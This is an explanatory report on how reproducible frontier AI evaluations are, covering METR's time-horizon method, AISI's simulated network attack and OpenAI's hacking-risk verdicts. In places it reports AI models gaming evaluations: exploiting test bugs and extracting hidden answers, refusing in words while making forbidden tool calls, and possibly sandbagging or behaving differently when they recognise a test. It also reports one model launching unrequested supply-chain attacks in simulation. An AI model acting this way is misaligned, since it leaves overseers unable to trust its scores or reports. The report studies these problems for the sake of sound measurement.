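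Each model then attempts every task several times. METR gives the number as six in its description of the procedure and as "typically 8" in a note from March 2026. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check the runs that look like cheating. METR then fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. With a larger *b*, the model goes more abruptly from succeeding to failing as tasks get longer. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which gives the same curve but makes *b* about 1.44 times as large.

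If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 0.6, then on a two-hour task log₂ h − log₂ t is −1, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. On a 30-minute task it is about 65%. At the 80% horizon, the probability is 0.8, so exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)) is 0.25 and b(log₂ h − log₂ t) is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so an hour must be halved 2.31 times, and the 80% horizon is 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes.

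The fitted *h* and *b* are the values that make the recorded passes and fails most likely. METR gives less weight to tasks from a family of similar ones, so 16 variants of one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore includes chance variation in both which tasks are in the suite and how each run turns out.

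Real slopes can be shallower than 0.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as of October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a *b* of about 0.4. At that slope, raising the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% moves the 50% horizon to about 24 hours, so small disagreements about scoring can change the reported horizon by many hours.

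### What the revisions changed

METR changed the tasks, the software and the curve fitting in early 2026. In January, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks that replaced one of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The removals and changes mostly dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could easily cheat on. METR also moved its runs from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In March it corrected an error in the curve fitting. Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, went through all three changes:

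| Version of the measurement | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Old suite, Vivaria | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 |
| Old suite, Inspect | 270 minutes | 106 to 1,258 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, Inspect | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 after the March correction | about 294 minutes | about 162 to 624 |

The new software lowered the horizon by 7%, and the new tasks then raised it by 19%. Both changes are small compared with the intervals. The new suite narrowed the interval a good deal, which METR attributes to the added tasks because they doubled the number of long tasks.

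Some other models' horizons moved further, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 falling by 35% and 57%. METR lists old and new figures for seven models, and six of the new figures fall inside the old intervals. The exception is one of the GPT-4 versions, which fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0. Because the horizons of old models fell and those of recent models rose, progress since 2023 looks faster on the new suite, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

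METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some very old ones needed a different harness, and some were far from the frontier when they came out. For models that developers have withdrawn, even METR can only re-analyse its old runs.

The March correction needed no new runs. METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions that the fitting program had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model solves most of the suite, so few results show where its success rate drops to half. If the curve falls too slowly from those successes, it crosses 50% at too long a task. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

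The same note tries other ways of analysing the Opus 4.6 runs:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only unpublished tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only unpublished tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is shorter even though its record is better. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can only fit these failures by becoming shallower, which pushes the 50% point outward. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours. A lower 50% horizon therefore doesn't always mean that the model is weaker.

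The noise correction adjusts for errors in the recorded task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With that much noise, the longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates. The correction is also uncertain, and METR warns against relying on the exact numbers.

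The drop from leaving out published tasks comes almost entirely from five AI research tasks that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. A model could have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

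The interval for Opus 4.6 in METR's data file runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so even the lowest figure in the table is just inside it. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein has urged people to take METR's warnings about noise literally.

### What outsiders can recompute

METR publishes its analysis code and the data for both suites but has released only 34 of the 228 tasks. Outsiders can therefore check nearly all of the analysis but cannot run most of the tasks themselves. In Gundersen's terms, they can attempt an analysis reproduction from METR's recorded outcome but need METR's cooperation for an outcome reproduction.

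The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that it is close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Fithian reports that his estimates predict held-out results better than the standard ones.

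*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum analysis from November 2026, concentrated on how long the tasks take people. Including the failed human attempts that METR leaves out raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If someone gives up on a task after five hours, the task probably takes longer than five hours, so ignoring the attempt makes the task look too short. METR defends leaving these attempts out by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. METR's own correction for noise in the human times lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. Both corrections are reasonable, but they change the horizon in opposite directions, and nobody has yet combined them.

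Doubling times were steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This is because if METR overstates every horizon by the same factor, the curve of progress shifts upward but its steepness does not change. ErnestScribbler says the steepness could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test this. AI wrote practically all of the code for this analysis, but the code is public.

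In a January 2026 list of caveats published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors also writes that the important results were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the forecast based on it, not the exact horizon of any particular model. He could not say whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, which is a problem for threshold claims because they concern particular models.

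*How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, points out that the old suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the leading models' horizons in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could have trained on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, and raised its model's horizon.

### When the model cheats

These re-analyses mostly take METR's record of passes and fails as given. That record depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheats (also called reward hacking) by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR's standard rule is to count such attempts as failures.

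METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its chart in April 2026. The model had a horizon of 5.7 hours under this rule and 13 hours when the exploits were counted as successes. These figures come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news report labelled as AI-generated, so the exact values may be inaccurate.

A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is better documented. METR (2026) tested it in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its usual harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR published three estimates from the same runs.

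Suppose a developer had promised to treat any model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours or more as dangerous. The cut-off is invented, but 40 hours is a working week and therefore a plausible number to choose. The earlier interval rule gives a firm verdict only if the whole interval lies on one side of the cut-off:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Verdict from the estimate alone | Verdict from the interval |
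|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Below | Cannot rule out, by a hair |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Above | Cannot rule out |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours (none given) | Above | No interval to apply |

The verdict based on the estimate alone changes with how cheating is treated, even though the transcripts are the same. The interval rule's verdict changes less but is not very informative. In the first row it depends on rounding, because an unrounded upper end of 39.8 hours would give "below". In the second row the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks.

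The three treatments also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks in the intended way when it is free to cheat. This may understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had existed. It is therefore a risky basis for a "below" verdict. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do. Finding a hidden answer takes skill, which may matter for a hacking threshold, but it is not evidence that the model can do a week of research.

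The best remedy is to repair the faulty tasks and rerun them. A second team might still see a different amount of cheating, since METR believes that the harness prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

Measuring a horizon at the 40-hour cut-off also requires extrapolation, however METR treats the cheating, because the Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, and it did not consider any of the three Sol figures robust.

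METR nevertheless judged that Sol does not meet the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, so even a perfect recomputation of the horizon would not check that judgment. Outsiders probably could not recompute the horizon anyway, because as of early October, the last update METR had logged to its public page was from May, before the Sol evaluation.

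OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Scores that depend on reporting rules

METR at least stated its rule and showed what the alternatives would give. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, May 2026) found that such disclosure is rare in research on AI agents. It examined 50 popular software repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported, alongside the headline score, how many rollouts (runs of an agent on a task) had failed, crashed or been skipped. Some programs count a crash as a wrong answer, while others drop it from the total, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which happened.

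They also documented 37 cases in which two testing programs report different success rates, costs or running times for the same or closely matched work. For example, the same open model scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with one program and 48.8% with another, because the programs worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently.

Masters and colleagues rescored saved outputs, changing only the scoring rule. The effect was at most one percentage point on simple tests (GPQA and a set of short programming problems) but larger on agent tests. On SWE-bench Verified, one system submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 problems and another submitted none for 4. The gap between the two systems is 15.6 percentage points if missing repairs count as failures and 13.3 if they are excluded.

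The largest shift, 20.9 points, comes from MLE-Bench, where agents enter old machine-learning competitions. They beat the median human entry in 34.2% of cases and won gold medals in 13.3%. These are different achievements, so the gap won't mislead a reader who knows which one the score refers to. The result for τ-bench, a test of tool use, is more worrying. One scoring rule checks the final state of a database, and others check the agent's tool calls. All are meant to show whether the agent did its job, yet the choice of rule moves scores by up to 16.9 points and reverses the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Masters and colleagues chose tests that already had at least two public scoring rules, so these shifts may be larger than is typical.

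Their remedy is to publish the full record of the runs in a "rollout card", which also states the scoring rule and lists what that rule ignored. Others can then apply a different rule to the saved record, or use it to answer questions that the original team didn't think of. One public data set, GAP, contains 4,855 agent responses that its creators had judged safe from the text alone. Without running any model again, Masters and colleagues checked the actions recorded alongside these responses and found that in 1,002 cases, about 21%, the agent had made a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of those cases, the agent had refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action.

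A rollout card would let a critic of the Sol figures go through the suspicious attempts and decide which to count as cheating, though it cannot stop a developer from choosing a flattering measure. METR's transcripts would reveal tasks that it keeps secret, so METR would have to redact them or restrict access. The card format allows both.

### What the horizon means for real work

People may agree on how to calculate a horizon and still disagree about what it means. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects first that the tasks must be scorable by a program, that none involves working with other agents, and that few require careful use of a limited resource or punish mistakes. He takes this list from METR's own paper and credits METR for its openness. He is harsher about the people who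 set the human times, whom he calls a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

The second objection affects the level of the horizon more than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error doesn't change the doubling time. METR accepts that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired. It adds that those people knew little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the code, could do in two hours.

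METR largely accepts the objection about realism too. In follow-up work, it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The January caveats add that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

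Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care METR took over its tasks but thinks the whole exercise is flawed because it uses human time to measure difficulty. METR's results partly support him. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so tasks that take people similar times can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Fithian's analysis gives METR some support, since it shows difficulty rising steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes. Human time therefore seems to be a fair guide to the average difficulty of many tasks, but a poor one for any single task.

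Marcus also complains that METR's blog and social media posts dropped the careful qualifications in its technical paper. METR's later caveats are blunt enough, but many more people have seen the chart than have read them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts built on METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. He concludes that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In that report, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

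METR's formula allows a rough comparison with its own figures. If every task is assigned the geometric midpoint of its band, about 2.8 or 5.7 hours, a curve through the two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Even the October figure is far below the 11.3 hours that METR measured for Sol under its strictest rule, so Naam is right about the gap. But the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131-day doubling time on METR's suite.

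Naam's claim about slow growth refers to the horizon at 80% success. The same curves support that claim, with a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This is weaker evidence, because both values are far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours. The mix of tasks that researchers gave to agents may also have changed over those months.

Naam's data weaken claims that a model has crossed a threshold more than claims that it hasn't, at least for thresholds about AI research. If models do worse at real research than on METR's tidy tasks, a time horizon over the cut-off is poor evidence that a model is dangerous, while one well under it becomes more reassuring.

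METR released a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, state in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. (Earlier that month METR had also published a study of research speed at Anthropic, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises.)

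The update also includes tasks that require judgement, where models did worse. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tasks partly address Witkin's complaint about realism, but they are harder to reproduce than coding tasks scored by a program, because a second panel of experts may disagree with the first about whether an evaluation is useful.

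## Repeating the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack

Software can record each stage a model reaches in taking over a simulated computer network, so nobody has to judge whether it succeeded. This should make the result easier to reproduce than an expert panel's opinion. But the published results come from at most ten full-length runs per model, so chance has a large effect on them.

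The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, calls its best-known simulated attack "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a small corporate network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

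In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The table also includes three models that AISI had tested before Mythos Preview. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

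| Model | Runs | Finished | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | 0 | 0% to 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |

### What ten runs can show

The intervals in the table are wide because very different models could produce the same count. A model that finishes only 7% of its runs in the long run still has about a 2.5% chance of finishing three or more out of ten. A model that finishes 65% has the same small chance of finishing three or fewer. The exact interval contains every rate between those two extremes. (The Wilson interval, used earlier for 100 tasks, would give 11% to 60% here. The exact method is more cautious, which is sensible with so few runs.)

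If the first Mythos checkpoint has a true success rate of 30%, two separate sets of ten runs would give the same number of successes only about 19% of the time. A second laboratory using the same checkpoint, network and settings should therefore expect a different count from AISI's, even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

The newer checkpoint finished 6 of its 10 runs and the first finished 3 of 10, but ten runs each are too few to tell the checkpoints apart. If the 9 completed runs were scattered at random among the 20, the checkpoints would still differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* = 0.37). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint.

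AISI cites the newer checkpoint as evidence that later versions of one model can differ meaningfully in ability. Its evidence goes beyond the 6 versus 3 completed runs on the first network. The first checkpoint never finished AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 runs. AISI did not report how many attempts the first checkpoint made on Cooling Tower. If it also made ten, an exact test that combines the two networks gives a *p* of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but there is room for reasonable doubt.

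The comparison with older models has a similar weakness. The first checkpoint succeeded three times and Claude Opus 4.6 did not succeed at all, which gives a *p* of 0.21. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But ten runs of 32 steps can't be treated as 320 separate trials, because a model that gets stuck early also misses many later steps. Testing the difference properly would require the step count for each of the ten runs per model, but AISI's chart shows averages and the range from worst run to best.

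Showing that a model *can* finish takes far fewer runs, because one genuine success is enough. The newer checkpoint had three successes on Cooling Tower, but checking whether they were genuine requires the transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate gives no information about how the model solved a task and can hide software bugs. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The published counts are enough for an outsider to redo every calculation above, but not for anyone to check whether the model finished the attack in the way the designers intended.

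### When every run fails

Developers who want to show that a model is below a threshold hope to see no successes at all. Suppose the model's true chance of finishing a run is *p*. The chance that it fails *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which such a streak of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

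The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is slightly too high for small *n* and very good from about 30 runs upward:

| Runs, all failed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

These bounds are a little lower than the ones in the first table because they put the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided intervals there use half of that risk for a lower bound, which is pointless when the count is zero.

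The ten failures of Opus 4.6 are therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. At that rate, someone who made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. However many runs the testers do, if all of them fail, the testers still cannot exclude at this confidence level that an attacker who tries equally often has a 95% chance of success. To provide reassurance, testers have to make many more attempts than the attacker would.

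The formula also depends on several assumptions, and a test can break any of them without anyone noticing:

- The runs must be independent. If the same fault in the network or the harness stops the model every time, ten failures are worth no more than one.
- Each run must have the same chance of success, with the same checkpoint, harness, safeguards and token limit. The bound applies to that combination only.
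- The scoring must catch every success. A crash, or a refusal by the model, that the testers count as a failure makes the bound too low.
- The model must be trying. A model that deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, will produce a reassuring zero.
- The bound covers attacks on this network. AISI has two such networks, so it has a sample of two from all the networks that an attacker might choose.

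More runs make the number in the table smaller but don't make any of these assumptions safer.

### How the token limit changes the score

The second assumption, that the bound applies only to the conditions tested, matters a great deal for The Last Ones. No model AISI tested finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. If AISI had set the limit at 10 million, the newer Mythos checkpoint would presumably have failed all ten runs, and the upper bound would have been 26%. With 100 million tokens, the same checkpoint finished 60% of its runs. The 26% bound, though correct for runs of 10 million tokens, would have been far too low for an attacker who could pay for 100 million.

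The number of completed steps also depends on the token limit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI's finding that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest limit. The 59% figure is for the tested model that improved most. It is presumably a relative increase, since AISI plots its results in steps, so a model that had completed 10 steps would complete about 16.

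AISI found the same effect on a larger set of shorter hacking tasks, in a study with Irregular, an AI security company. The study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The study suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which works out at about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the model would score 17.5% with 10 million tokens and 23% with 20 million. If a developer had promised to treat a success rate of 20% as dangerous (an invented cut-off), whether this model counted as dangerous would depend on the token limit, which many published evaluations don't report.

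Token limits also affect time horizons. AISI estimated the leading models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI uses the smaller limit to track progress because it allows new models to be compared with old ones, and because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. The smaller limit would be a bad choice for deciding whether a model is safe. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first, and these are usually the tasks that worry people.

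In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested how general the effect is. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. They ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, with compute limits far above the usual ones, and added AISI's existing results for The Last Ones and 71 shorter hacking tasks. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly and summarise their own earlier work when the record got too long.

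The effect of raising the token limit varied a lot between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the sample had only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, nearly doubling an already generous limit of 16 million added 0.3 points. Scores on a set of difficult medical questions rose almost not at all. On the 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually do better at large limits, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, and an evaluator who keeps it for consistency will underestimate the newer model by more than the older one.

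On The Last Ones, three of the five models in the study were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the newer Mythos checkpoint had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as levelled off if its slope over the last doubling of tokens is less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 32 steps and at most ten runs, one extra step in one run would exceed that threshold. So "levelled off" means that the runs, taken together, made no further progress between 50 million and 100 million tokens. Runs that had already completed all 32 steps could not improve. The failed runs seem to have been stuck, and more tokens alone might not have helped. In April AISI had found the first Mythos checkpoint still improving at the same limit, so even two versions of one model can differ.

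AISI says that if performance is still rising when a test stops, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. A model that can finish some proportion of its runs with 100 million tokens can finish at least that proportion with 200 million, because it could stop at 100 million. Models sometimes do worse in longer runs, but an attacker can use the shorter limit. Even when performance has levelled off, the score is still only a lower bound if a better harness could raise it. For example, GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's simulated networks when its harness summarises earlier work to save space.

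"Lower bound" here refers to the true success rate, though, and AISI observed only ten runs. The observed 30% could be above the true rate at 100 million tokens by chance, since the interval runs from 7% to 65%. The score is also not a lower bound on what a model could do to a real company, because The Last Ones has no defenders or alarms and is easier than a well-protected network. AISI concludes only that the first Mythos checkpoint can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them.

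A July note by METR (2026) on measuring model ability suggests that a raw score is enough if spending beyond a reasonable budget hardly changes it. If extra spending still raises the score a lot, the measure has to take spending into account. By this standard, a single score is enough for the medical questions but not for most models on AISI's hacking tests.

### OpenAI's cyber designations

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for dangerous hacking ability, High and the more serious Critical. In 2026 OpenAI reached three verdicts about them:

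| Date | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Cannot rule out Critical |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |

The first comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, Reuters reported the second, and the third comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Only the September verdict puts a model above the threshold, a claim that needs positive evidence. It was OpenAI's first Critical designation for hacking and came only 25 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. To check the change, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI had run new tests, tested a later checkpoint, improved its harness or reinterpreted the same results.

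AISI's results are directly relevant to the February verdict because AISI tested the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The model failed all five of its full-length runs on The Last Ones, which puts an upper bound of 45% on its success rate. That result is compatible with "cannot rule out", but also with the model being well below High. Because OpenAI's verdict was a precaution, five failures could not have contradicted it, so they do not reproduce it either.

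AISI published a different kind of test of Astra on 28 September. It ran the model in simulations where it could carry out a supply-chain attack, though nobody had asked it to. Such an attack reaches a target through software or services the target depends on. AISI found that Astra engaged in these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test mainly measures what the model does without being told to, but completing the attack is also evidence of ability, at least in a simulation.

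AISI's two tests can corroborate OpenAI's verdicts, but neither reproduces them. Even interpretation reproduction, the loosest degree, would require AISI to reach the same verdict about the same threshold, which it did not try to do. AISI says that its evidence on hacking does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

How strongly the results support a claim that a model has crossed a safety threshold depends on what the threshold requires. If it requires taking over small networks without defenders, that is close to what The Last Ones measures, and finishing six of ten attempts would be strong evidence that a model had crossed it. If it requires attacks on well-protected targets, the same result shows only that the model has some of the necessary skills, and repeating the test would not show whether it has the others. AISI is building networks with active defences,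 which would help more than extra runs of the current one.

In response to the September verdict, OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. If the public version fails an outsider's test, the result mostly reflects those refusals. To challenge the designation, a second team would need the model without its safeguards, as AISI had for its supply-chain test.

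### Whether tests can establish "below"

None of OpenAI's three verdicts is that a model is below a threshold, which is the claim that tests support least well. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no amount of testing with current methods can support it. Testers know that a model has an ability when it succeeds, but when it fails they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and training they tried. They have no principled way to tell whether somebody else could get better performance from it.

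CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking tasks, includes tests of whether a model can exploit buffer overflows, a common type of memory fault in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. With a better harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A faithful rerun of the original test would have given about 5% again.

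A developer can limit a threshold claim to one kind of attack, claiming that an attacker with specified skills and a specified budget could not use the model to carry it out within a specified period. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They write that for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people can get the model to do, so a claim is possible in principle if evaluators are better at this than attackers. They think evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state. They also consider it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important routes of attack or failed to bring out the models' full ability.

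Testers can use the 3/n argument to estimate how many runs such a limited claim would require. Suppose the attacker has 1 billion tokens, enough for ten attempts at The Last Ones with 100 million each, and the developer wants to show that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 10%. The chance of success per attempt must then be under about 1%. To establish this with 95% confidence, the testers need 285 runs without a success, which would use up to 28.5 billion tokens.

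Testers who see only failures must spend about 4 times as much as the attacker to show that the attacker's chance of success is below 50%, about 28 times as much for 10%, and about 300 times as much for 1%. These ratios are the same for any attacker's budget. Testers can afford this if the attacker has a few hundred dollars. AISI paid an average of about $10 per run at 50 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks, so 300 runs would cost about $3,000. No evaluator could afford it if the attacker had the resources of a state.

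These figures assume that the attacker makes separate attempts of the same length as the testers' runs. An attacker might do better with one run of a billion tokens, especially with a model whose performance is still rising at 100 million. The testers would have to try that as well. But real attackers risk detection every time they fail, and The Last Ones doesn't include that risk, so the danger from repeated attempts could be smaller than calculated here.

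A stated budget also needs a date. If the price of tokens falls to a tenth, someone who could afford runs of 10 million tokens can afford runs of 100 million. The newer Mythos checkpoint never finished the attack with the smaller budget, but finished more than half the time with the larger one. Harnesses also improve, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. A claim that a model is below a threshold should therefore expire, and the developer should test again before it does. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, since the developer can restrict it if the new test goes badly. It doesn't work once the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen, because attackers can then retrain the model and keep it indefinitely.

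Better statistics do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) ask developers to state and defend three assumptions about any model they call safe: that they have considered every relevant route to harm, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and that they have adequately brought out the model's ability. The second assumption is stricter than it sounds, because it requires that a model that fails the test could not succeed at the real attack by some other means.

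The first Mythos checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower, but AISI explained that it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Similarly, a model might be unable to plan a 32-step attack and still be very good at finding serious flaws in widely used software. We could not infer anything about that danger from a zero on The Last Ones.

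The reply fails altogether for one kind of risk, a model that causes harm on its own initiative. The claim then can't be limited by a human attacker's skill and budget, and the model may be able to use, or hide, abilities that the testers never found. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores could lead to restrictions on it, and the model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reported that in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that it was being tested, compared with none in the versions used for comparison. The correct answers are reassuring, though a model that recognises a test could in principle behave differently outside it.

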